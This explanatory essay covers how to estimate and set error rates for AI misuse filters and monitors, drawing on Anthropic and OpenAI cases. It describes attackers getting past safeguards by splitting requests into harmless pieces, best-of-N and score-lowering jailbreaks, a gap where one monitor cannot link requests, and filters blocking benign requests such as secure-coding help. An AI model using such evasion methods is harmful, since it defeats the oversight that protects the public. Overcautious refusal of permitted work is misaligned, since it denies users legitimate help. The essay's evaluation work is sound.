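Researchers who test polygraphs on real suspects need to know who was guilty, and many have relied on confessions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, criticized this practice because a failed polygraph can itself lead to a confession. Examiners press suspects who fail the test for a confession, and suspects who believe the machine works may give one. A failed test can also direct the police toward evidence they would otherwise have missed.

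The council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass confess, there are 60 confessions in the first group and 10 in the second. A study limited to the 70 cases confirmed by confession would report a sensitivity of 60/70, or 86%, but the polygraph detected only 67% of the guilty suspects.

This example can be turned into a general formula. Let S be the true sensitivity, and let r be how many times more likely a guilty person is to be confirmed after a positive test than after a negative one. Then

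apparent sensitivity = S × r / (S × r + 1 − S)

In the polygraph example, S = 2/3 and r = 3. In the account example, investigators confirmed all 300 of the malicious accounts that the filter flagged, while outside reports confirmed 20 of the roughly 198 it missed. That makes r about 10, so a true sensitivity of 60% appears to be 94%. With the same r, a filter that caught only 30% of malicious accounts would appear to catch 81%.

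The better studies had this problem too. Of the 194 polygraph studies that the council examined, only 57 met minimal scientific standards and had usable accuracy data. The council found no field experiments. The best criminal field studies used past cases in which the truth had later become known, but they usually didn't report whether the polygraph had helped reveal it.

The council suggested several better designs, some of which would suit a misuse filter. Examiners could hide the real readings from the person who questions the suspect, so that the result can't prompt a confession. A developer could run a new filter without letting it block requests, and keep its flags from investigators until they have decided each case. Some requests are too dangerous to let through, but for those the developer can still hide which of two filters raised the flag.

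Another suggestion was to test the polygraph on spies investigators had caught by other means. A developer could test a filter the same way, by collecting malicious accounts reported by victims, police or other companies and counting how many the filter had flagged. If outsiders reported 50 accounts and the filter had flagged 30 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%. This figure could easily be too low, because a flagged account that gets banned quickly has less time to hurt anyone who might report it. It could also be too high if outsiders mostly notice clumsy attackers, whom the filter also finds easily.

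### Bans that repeat the filter's verdict

Developers have more data on bans than on any other outcome. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. The overturned bans equal about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage measures how many bans were wrong, because most banned users didn't appeal, and those who did may have been unusually likely to be innocent, or unusually persistent.

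If a filter's flags lead directly to bans, comparing flags with bans only shows that the ban system works. Suppose a developer has banned 1,000 accounts. The filter's flags prompted 800 of the bans, and something else, such as a tip from another company, prompted the other 200. The filter flags 50 of those 200 when it is run on their records. It therefore catches 850 of all 1,000 banned accounts, or 85%, but only 25% of the accounts whose bans it didn't prompt. The 25% is probably too low, because most of the accounts that the filter finds easily were already among the 800. But the 85% includes 800 matches that were guaranteed in advance, so every ban record should include what prompted the ban.

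Companies also ban accounts for many reasons other than malicious intent. Anthropic's misuse report describes two research projects on venoms and toxins that had stated therapeutic aims but could also have produced harmful compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its limits on where people may use Claude. The company writes of the scientists in its five biology cases, ["We do not assert that they intended harm."](#) Labeling these bans as examples of malicious intent in a classifier's training data would go beyond what Anthropic claims.

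Counting accounts can give one actor too much weight. Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a single organization that was copying Claude's abilities. A classifier that recognized this organization's requests would be credited with thousands of successes for detecting one actor. Counting accounts can also hide an actor's history, because a banned user who returns on a new account has a clean record. When Anthropic banned accounts tied to a platform that served virologists in regions it doesn't supply, the operator returned within days and was soon using new identities.

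### Learning from confirmed attackers and everyone else

Bans and investigations usually produce a list of probable attackers but no list of people known to be harmless, so everyone else is unlabeled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for such data, notes that an unlabeled case may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody selected for labeling. Treating every unlabeled person as benign would therefore mislabel any undiscovered attackers.

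Elkan and Noto proposed a well-known way around this in 2008. Suppose only malicious accounts ever get confirmed, and each has the same chance c of confirmation. For an account with features x, such as its wording and payment history,

P(confirmed | x) = c × P(malicious | x)

A developer can estimate the probability that an account is confirmed as malicious by training an ordinary classifier to separate confirmed accounts from all the others. Dividing the classifier's score by c, the share of malicious accounts that are confirmed, gives the probability that the account is malicious. If c is 25%, an account with a score of 0.10 has a 40% chance of being malicious, and 300 confirmed attackers imply 1,200 in total.

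To estimate c, the developer can average the classifier's scores over confirmed attackers held out of training. If only malicious accounts have these attackers' features, P(malicious | x) is 1 and each score should equal c. This condition fails when attackers and benign users send identical text. If half of the accounts with the same features as each attacker's are benign, the estimate of c will be half its true value, and the estimated number of attackers will be 2,400 instead of 1,200.

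The method's main assumption is that every attacker is equally likely to be confirmed. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this "selected completely at random", meaning that the labeled positives are a random subsample of all the positives. This assumption is the same as setting r to 1 in the polygraph formula. If it held, the share of confirmed attackers that the filter had flagged would be a fair estimate of sensitivity, with no need for an audit. But when flags trigger the investigations, flagged attackers are far more likely to be confirmed than unflagged ones.

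The errors can be large. Take 400 blatant attackers, 60% of whom get confirmed, and 2,000 careful ones, 3% of whom do. That gives 240 + 60 = 300 confirmed accounts. Even if the classifier can tell both groups from benign users perfectly, its average score over the confirmed accounts is

(240 × 0.60 + 60 × 0.03) / 300 ≈ 0.49

The developer would conclude that there are about 617 attackers, when there are 2,400. They would give each careful attacker a 6% chance of being malicious and each blatant one a 123% chance, which is impossible and so shows that something is wrong.

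Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) say in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive and unlabeled data have a selection bias, because the labeled cases may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive. They found that allowing for this bias improved the trained classifiers, even when they didn't know how the labeled cases had been selected. This helps with training, but a random audit is still better for validation, because the developer controls how accounts are selected and doesn't have to guess.

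### What published cases establish

Anthropic's misuse report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to dating fraud. Its evidence of purpose is often much stronger than a classifier could get from one request. For example, a buyer of equipment for Russian defense customers made requests that each looked mundane, such as a price quote or a supplier search. But the buyer also wrote briefings for a director that described the work as a way to evade European trade controls.

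Cases like this show that harmful intent can be invisible in single exchanges. One app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like an ordinary roleplay service, and Anthropic says that no exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so reading single exchanges more accurately would not have helped. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian user who built fake login pages, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the same user split the work into small pieces.

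The technique a person uses is weak evidence of their intent. For example, a suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Both activities used the same skills and possibly some of the same requests.

The cases in Anthropic's report don't give an error rate. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so a tally of successes and failures would reflect how the company selected them. The report also has no count of all malicious users to divide by, and it can't include operations that nobody discovered.

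Even an absence of cases is hard to interpret. Apart from one campaign to copy the model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or the related Mythos models, which have stronger filters. The filters may have stopped the attackers, but Anthropic also reports that staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. A low number of confirmed attacks on one model can mean that attackers went elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many attacks the model's filter would miss.

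### Traffic that nobody checked

A missing outcome can also mean that monitoring was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters didn't run on platforms where contractors talked to its models to provide feedback. About 50,000 people had access. A marker meant for internal use switched off the blocking and the logging, so none of the traffic reached review.

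The filter produced no flags on this traffic during those eleven months, so no flag could prompt an investigation. A validator who counted outcomes would have found no misuse, whatever the contractors had done. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic didn't consider the platforms and rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since raised that rating to low.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual use and no clearly concerning misuse.

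This is fairly reassuring about obvious misuse, and unlike in ordinary logs, no filter had cut the conversations short. But staff can't find the misuse Sonnet 5 missed by reading only the transcripts it flagged. A random sample of the others would help only a little. If staff read 3,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.1%, which is still 133,000 of the 133 million. The contractors were also paid workers screened by outside vendors, sometimes poorly, so their rate of misuse may differ from the public's.

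### A flagged account before a shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, DW reports.

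Any validation that used later violence as its label would have counted this flag as a false positive after six months of follow-up and as correct after nine. The attack is also better evidence of the user's intent in February than in June, because plans can form or harden over eight months. A label for intent at the time of the messages would have to be based on the messages and other evidence from that period, and reviewers should judge that evidence without knowing what happened later.

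The case doesn't show how precise OpenAI's detection was. To measure precision, someone would need to follow up every account the company flagged for the same reason, including those whose owners never hurt anyone. The case also doesn't show that the ban had no effect on the user, since nobody can observe what she would have done without it.

Even the number of hits and misses depends on whether one counts people or accounts. The shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company had detected her but had found only one of her two accounts, and the outcome label for the second came from the police.

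## Estimating error rates in live traffic, where misuse is rare

Known attacks show whether a filter caught or missed particular people, but to learn how often it makes mistakes, a developer has to estimate errors across all traffic, most of it probably benign. The natural starting point is the flag rate, because the developer can count flags directly.

### What a flag rate establishes

The equation given earlier ties the flag rate to the quantities the developer wants to know:

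flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If F is the flag rate and π is the prevalence of misuse, the false positive rate is at most F / (1 − π), when every flag is wrong, and at least (F − π) / (1 − π), when the filter flags every malicious exchange. These limits are close together when misuse is rare. For example, if F is 0.05% and at most 1 exchange in 10,000 is malicious, the false positive rate is between 0.04% and 0.05%. A low flag rate is good evidence that few benign exchanges are wrongly flagged, but it is no evidence of how many malicious exchanges the filter misses.

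Anthropic has published two figures of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), adding the classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With so few, the 95% interval would be wide, from about 0.23 to 0.59 points. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything.

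Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.05% includes every flag, while the 0.38% is the percentage-point increase in refusals over the model without classifiers. That increase excludes flags on requests the model would have refused anyway. The older classifiers therefore probably flagged more than 0.38% of requests, and the real drop may be larger than the comparison suggests. The rate at which Claude Fable 5's filter triggers its fallback is also a count of flags, so comparing it with the 0.38% has the same problem.

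### How precision depends on an unknown

The same quantities determine precision:

precision = prevalence × sensitivity / flag rate

With a flag rate of 0.05%, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, this is 0.00001 × 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1.8%. About 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong, although the filter leaves more than 99.95% of benign exchanges alone. Other values for the prevalence change the result enormously. For 10 million exchanges, of which the filter flags 5,000:

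| Prevalence | Malicious exchanges | Caught at 90% sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged exchanges. If 18 of 1,000 are malicious, precision is about 1.8%. If the filter flags 500 exchanges per million, it therefore catches about 9 malicious ones per million. That result is consistent with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and 90% sensitivity, but also with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and 9% sensitivity. To tell these apart, reviewers also have to read exchanges that the filter didn't flag.

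### Sampling by score

Reading unflagged exchanges at random is slow. If the filter misses 10 malicious exchanges in 10 million, a reviewer would read about a million before finding one. The filter's scores can help, since its misses are more likely to have scores just below the threshold:

1. Divide the traffic into bands by score.
2. Choose what share of each band to review, with a higher share near the threshold, and draw at random within each band.
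3. Hide the scores from the reviewers.
4. Divide the size of each band by the number reviewed. The result is the weight, or how many exchanges each reviewed one stands for.
5. Multiply the malicious exchanges found in each band by its weight, and add up the results.

Here is an invented audit of 10 million exchanges:

| Score band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Weight | Malicious found | Estimated malicious |
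|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Lower | 9,975,000 | 3,000 | 3,325 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 90/110, or 82%. Without the weights, 20 malicious exchanges among 6,000 reviewed would give an estimated prevalence of 0.33%, 300 times the weighted estimate.

However, the 82% assumes that the lowest band contains no malicious exchanges, and finding none in 3,000 reviews can't establish that. By the rule of three, the band could contain up to 9,975, in which case sensitivity would be 0.9%. Finding one in the sample would add 3,325 to the estimated number missed and cut sensitivity to 2.6%. Lowering the upper limit to 100 missed exchanges would take about 300,000 reviews. The 82% is best reported as the sensitivity among exchanges that scored near or above the threshold, with the upper limit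 for the lowest band stated separately.

A random sample of low-scoring exchanges is still worth reviewing, because it can reveal a kind of attack that the filter doesn't recognize. If 1 in 1,000 low-scoring exchanges belonged to such an attack, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one 95% of the time.

Under a rule from survey statistics, when malicious cases are rare in every band, the share of each band to review should be proportional to the square root of its malicious share. A band with 1 malicious exchange per 1,000 then gets about 32 times the review rate of a band with 1 per million. In the example, the lowest band is so large that it would still get most of the reviews. Splitting it by something other than the score, such as signs of payment fraud, could help reviewers decide where to look.

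### Correcting the flag rate

Rogan and Gladen published another approach in 1978. They solved the flag-rate equation for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a filter flags 10% of a high-risk group of accounts, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the prevalence of misuse is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 6.7%. A small error in the specificity has little effect on this estimate.

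It does a lot of harm when misuse is rare. With a flag rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, three nearly identical false positive rates give completely different answers:

| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.0450% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.0491% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0510% | Below zero |

To distinguish a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 from zero, a developer would need to measure the false positive rate on roughly 24 million exchanges known to be benign. The correction is therefore useful for groups where misuse is fairly common, but not for traffic as a whole.

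### Combining model labels with human labels

A language model can read far more exchanges than people can, though it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the model's average:

estimate = model's malicious share in the large sample + (reviewers' malicious share − model's malicious share in the small sample)

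Suppose a model labels 0.12% of 1 million exchanges about cybersecurity as malicious. People also review a random 10,000 of these exchanges and label 14 as malicious. The model had labeled 15 of the same 10,000 as malicious, including 12 of the reviewers' 14. The estimated share of malicious exchanges is 0.12% + (0.14% − 0.15%) = 0.11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.15%. The human labels alone would give an interval of 0.07% to 0.21%.

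The interval shrinks because the model and the reviewers disagreed on only 5 exchanges, fewer than the 14 that the reviewers labeled malicious. If the model had wrongly flagged 30 more exchanges in the small sample, this basic version would be less precise than the human labels alone. Later versions avoid most of that loss of precision by giving an unreliable model less weight. Even so, a model would have to be extremely accurate to help much when only 1 exchange in 100,000 is malicious.

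### When the reviewers are wrong

Both methods assume the reviewers' labels are correct. A developer using the Rogan–Gladen correction might estimate sensitivity from staged attacks and specificity from live exchanges that reviewers labeled benign. If the reviewers mistake every attacker for a benign user, the group labeled benign includes all the traffic. The measured false positive rate then equals the flag rate, and the estimated prevalence is zero. The correction fails whenever mislabeled cases change the measured false positive rate by as much as the prevalence times the sensitivity.

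Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of exchanges that reviewers would label malicious if they read every one. This share equals the true prevalence only if the reviewers' false alarms equal their misses in number. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 benign exchanges as malicious and the true prevalence is 1 in 100,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. Having them read more exchanges narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

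OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. To produce this estimate, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labeled the results automatically. The labels describe the model's replies rather than users' intent, but false alarms affect both kinds of estimate in the same way. If the automatic labeler wrongly marked 5 acceptable replies in 100,000, more than half of the 8.6 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

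OpenAI also checked the method on an older model, GPT-5.5, and found that simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. This result supports the simulation, but it can't reveal mistakes the labeler makes on both simulated and actual data. Comparing two models is safer than relying on either model's rate alone, provided the labeler makes similar mistakes on both models.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and organizations

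An error rate also depends on what the developer counts:

| Unit | What counts as malicious | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A harmful request | An attack split into harmless-looking requests |
| Conversation | A harmful request or pattern within one session | An attack spread over several sessions |
| Account | A user with a malicious purpose | One attacker with many accounts, or a thief using someone else's |
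| Organization | A group using the model for harm | One dishonest employee in a legitimate company |

A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of messages will wrongly flag a larger share of accounts. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a benign user who sends n messages gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, which is 2.5% for 50 messages and 39% for 1,000. In practice, the same penetration testers probably get flagged repeatedly, so the false flags are concentrated in fewer accounts.

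Sensitivity can change even more. If an attacker splits an attack into 30 messages that an expert would each label benign, a filter that flags none of them makes no errors at the message level but misses an attacker at the account level, and better message labels won't remove this discrepancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recognizes that users can combine individually allowed steps across sessions, accounts and products, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk by whole operations and campaigns. OpenAI also says it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. But its separate monitor for misbehaving agents can't connect some requests sent through one of its APIs, because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. One customer account can also represent thousands of people when a company builds a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*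 (2026) describes an optional safety identifier that such customers can use to mark each end user's requests.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Monitoring larger units requires keeping data, which many companies don't want an AI developer to do. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, even for customers whose data it had previously discarded. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then deleting it isn't enough. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work.

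Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read them. The system entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

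Having customers review the flags could produce better labels, because their staff can find out whether an employee had permission for a security test. But each customer may apply a different standard, and a company that is misusing the model would be reviewing its own flags. Unless customers report their findings, Anthropic can count the flags but can't calculate their precision. To estimate how much misuse goes unflagged, a customer would also have to review some unflagged activity. This would add to the work of staffing the alert queue, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says already falls to the customer.

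The window length also matters. An attacker who takes one step every ten days would leave only three or four steps in any 30-day window, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't argue for 30 days in particular. A developer should therefore report the window length along with the sensitivity.

### OpenAI's published monitor figures

OpenAI has published some error rates for its misuse monitors. They work in two stages: a fast classifier picks out content on a sensitive topic, and a reasoning model then decides which risk category it belongs to. The figures come from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, and the one for GPT-5.6, from July:

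| What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex: cybersecurity topic classifier | Over 90% | Not given | Synthetic labels on examples representing live traffic |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: reasoning monitor, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | Cybersecurity experts' labels on deliberately hard cases |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: reasoning monitor, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | Same |
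| GPT-5.6: whole system, biology | 94.8% | Not given | Cases checked by experts and OpenAI staff |
| GPT-5.6: whole system, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given | Same |

These rates don't measure how often the classifiers catch malicious people. OpenAI asked the experts to separate harmful actions and high-risk dual-use content from everything else, so flagging an exploit request counts as correct even if a hired tester sent it. The topic classifier reaches 90% because OpenAI chose its threshold to meet that target.

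The hard cases included requests on the border between high and low risk, and successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall on ordinary misuse could therefore be higher than 77.8%. Precision on live traffic could be higher or lower than 37.1%, because the share of harmful cases and the difficulty of the harmless ones both differ between the test and live use. If 10% of the test prompts were harmful, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. A filter with that error rate on live traffic would be unusable, but most users don't send borderline exploit requests. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more of the dangerous interactions.

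The GPT-5.6 test set mixed borderline cases from live traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. If the investigators found their cases by following up the monitor's earlier flags, verification bias would make the monitor's recall look too high. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on responses and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks mostly miss the same cases, since independent misses would have given about 95%. Checking the response as well as the prompt would then add much less protection than one might expect.

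The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes the same kind of internal test set and adds an outside test by SecureBio. The protected model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. Together, the figures show the trade-off, but they include the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks.

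Recall figures for other monitors can be mistaken for recall on misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 97.6% recall on 21 internal transcripts, but that monitor is meant to detect misbehavior by the model, not misuse by people.

### Drift after news events and policy changes

All of these estimates can go out of date. News can change benign traffic, as the nuclear classifier's false alarms during events in the Middle East showed. Suppose a similar event doubles a filter's flag rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, and every extra flag is on someone asking about the news. A developer who applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old false positive rate of 0.0491% would estimate a prevalence of about 1 in 1,800, more than fifty times the previous estimate, although no new attackers had arrived. Reviewing a fresh sample of flags would quickly reveal the mistake.

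Policy changes can have an even larger effect. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. That doesn't mean they catch ten times as many attackers. If a flag rate rose from 0.05% to 0.5% while 1 exchange in 100,000 was malicious, precision would then be at most 0.2%, even if every malicious exchange were flagged. A policy change can also change the unit being counted. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI moved suspicious users to a less capable model. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it stopped doing so for cybersecurity and began blocking individual messages for some groups of users, so intervention counts under the two policies aren't comparable.

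The measuring tools can also change. OpenAI changed its simulation method so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts against what happened.

A developer who keeps old traffic and old versions of the filter can separate some of these effects by running both versions on both months' traffic. Here are some invented flag rates:

| | Old filter | New filter |
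|---|---|---|
| June traffic | 0.05% | 0.40% |
| July traffic | 0.06% | 0.50% |

Replacing the old filter with the new one raises the flag rate on June's traffic eightfold, while the change in traffic from June to July raises the old filter's flag rate by only a fifth. If the new filter was already blocking people in July, some of July's traffic is a reaction to it. A blocked user who rewords a request five times can add five more flagged messages, so it is worth repeating the comparison by conversation and by account.

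## Setting thresholds and responses when the error rates are uncertain

A developer has to choose a setting for a filter even when an audit has only narrowed its sensitivity to between 30% and 93%. The best setting depends on how likely a sender is to be malicious and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a developer can either act against a request or leave it alone. Write p for the probability that the sender is malicious, C1 for the cost of acting against a benign sender, and C2 for the cost of failing to act against a malicious one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving the request alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

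p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Here are the thresholds for three responses, with invented costs:

| Response | C1 | C2 | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a less capable model | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Suspending the account | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Reporting the user to the police | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |

The same score can therefore justify a mild response but not a severe one. In the earlier live-traffic example, about 1.8% of the filter's flags were correct. That is more than enough to justify a fallback, not quite enough for a suspension, and far too little for a call to the police. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack but decided not to alert the police.

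C2 should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If a fallback has already prevented four-fifths of the harm, a police report can prevent at most the remaining 2,000, and the threshold for reporting rises to 5,000/7,000, or 71%. C2 is also small if an attacker can easily get the same help from another company's model. Upgrading the fallback model lowers both C1 and C2, because it gives more help to wrongly flagged users and to attackers.

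A classifier's score usually isn't p, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of malice. The developer can estimate p by reviewing a random sample of requests with similar scores. This works well for severe responses. For example, if reviewers find that 50 of 100 sampled requests are malicious, the 95% interval for p is about 40% to 60%, which is above the 33% needed for a police report.

The threshold for a fallback is much harder to check. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 requests and find no malicious ones to show that p is below 0.01%. If they mislabeled 1 benign request in 1,000, those mistakes alone would raise the estimate to ten times the threshold. So a developer has to set the thresholds for mild responses largely by judgment.

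### Choosing a setting from a range

Often a developer can narrow prevalence or sensitivity only to a range. One approach is to compare the options at both ends. Suppose a filter has two possible thresholds on the same score, and between 1 and 10 of every million exchanges are malicious:

- The narrow setting wrongly flags 500 exchanges per million and catches 60% of the malicious ones.
- The wide setting wrongly flags 20,000 and catches 90%.

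With the fallback costs of 1 and 10,000, the expected costs per million exchanges are:

| | 1 malicious exchange | 10 malicious exchanges | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow setting | 4,500 | 40,500 | 10,500 |
| Wide setting | 21,000 | 30,000 | 16,500 |

A setting's regret is how much more it costs than the best available setting in the same situation. With 10 malicious exchanges, the narrow setting costs 10,500 more than the wide one. With 1 malicious exchange, the wide setting costs 16,500 more than the narrow one. A developer who wants to minimize worst-case cost should choose the wide setting, while one who wants to minimize worst-case regret should choose the narrow setting.

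If one setting had produced a lower loss at both ends of the range, it would also have done so everywhere in between, because the losses rise in a straight line with the number of malicious exchanges. When sensitivity is also a range, the developer should check all four combinations of the end values.

The worst case depends heavily on the top of the assumed range. If the developer assumed up to 50 malicious exchanges per million instead of 10, both methods would favor the wide setting. Someone who already wants a wide filter can therefore justify it by assuming a high maximum.

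A setting's regret depends on which other settings it is compared with. Suppose the developer adds a third setting that catches every attack but wrongly flags 22,000 exchanges. The narrow setting's largest regret rises to 18,500 and the new setting's is 17,500, so the wide setting's is now the smallest, although neither original setting has changed.

Publishing the break-even point with the decision is therefore useful, because readers can then judge whether misuse is common enough to justify the wide setting. The wide setting makes 19,500 more wrong flags, so it must catch at least 1.95 more malicious exchanges per million to be worthwhile. Since it catches an extra 30% of malicious exchanges, it is better if more than 6.5 exchanges per million are malicious.

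The same calculation works when the sensitivity is uncertain. Suppose 5 exchanges per million were malicious and the narrow setting caught between 30% and 80% of them. The wide setting would be better only if the narrow one caught less than 51%.

To choose between the settings, the developer only needs to know how many attacks are among the roughly 19,500 exchanges per million that the wide setting flags and the narrow one doesn't. Attacks that both settings miss cause the same loss either way, so they can't affect the choice. Reviewing the 19,500 is still a lot of work, since only about two would be malicious at the break-even point, but it is far easier than searching the other 980,000. A measurement is worth at most the regret it could prevent, which is no more than 10,500 per million exchanges for a developer who would otherwise choose the narrow setting.

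### What a safety margin does

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably benign requests as a safety margin, and the threshold rule gives one reason for doing so. At a threshold of 0.01%, 9,999 of every 10,000 requests right at the threshold are benign, but a developer who considers missing a harmful request 10,000 times as bad as blocking a benign one should still block them all.

Anthropic also justifies the margin as a way to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and dangerous ones score 60 or higher. If the threshold is also 60, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 5 points gets a dangerous request with a score of 62 past the filter. If the threshold is 40, the same jailbreak only lets through requests with scores below 45, which are mostly harmless. A jailbreak that lowers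 scores by 30 points would still get the dangerous request past either threshold.

The margin makes false positive rates harder to interpret. If the label records the sender's purpose, false positives include both harmless requests inside the margin, which the developer intended to block, and harmless requests outside it, which the classifier blocked by mistake. A developer should report the two separately so that it's clear whether to improve the classifier or shrink the margin.

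### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of trusted organizations. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger cybersecurity safety margin than it had used in any earlier launch. It also sent most biology and chemistry requests, and any requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable's abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

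Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This number counts sessions with a fallback for any reason, so it isn't a false positive rate. If exactly 5% of sessions had one fallback each, there would be 50,000 fallbacks per million sessions. Using the invented harm values of 1 for a fallback and 10,000 for a missed serious attack, those fallbacks would be worthwhile if they stopped at least five serious attacks. Anthropic's evidence about missed attacks came from testing, including an outside bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak (one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior) in more than 1,000 hours.

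Security researchers complained almost immediately. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback. He thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Another researcher triggered it by requesting a code review. But a researcher at an AI cybersecurity startup told TechCrunch it was better to start strict and relax the guardrails over time. The biology filter was also very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

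These complaints prove that the filter blocked some harmless requests, but not how often. They also can't show that it used keywords, since a trained classifier that reacts to certain words would look the same to a user. Anthropic's later list of cybersecurity categories puts secure coding under benign use, which the classifiers aren't meant to block.

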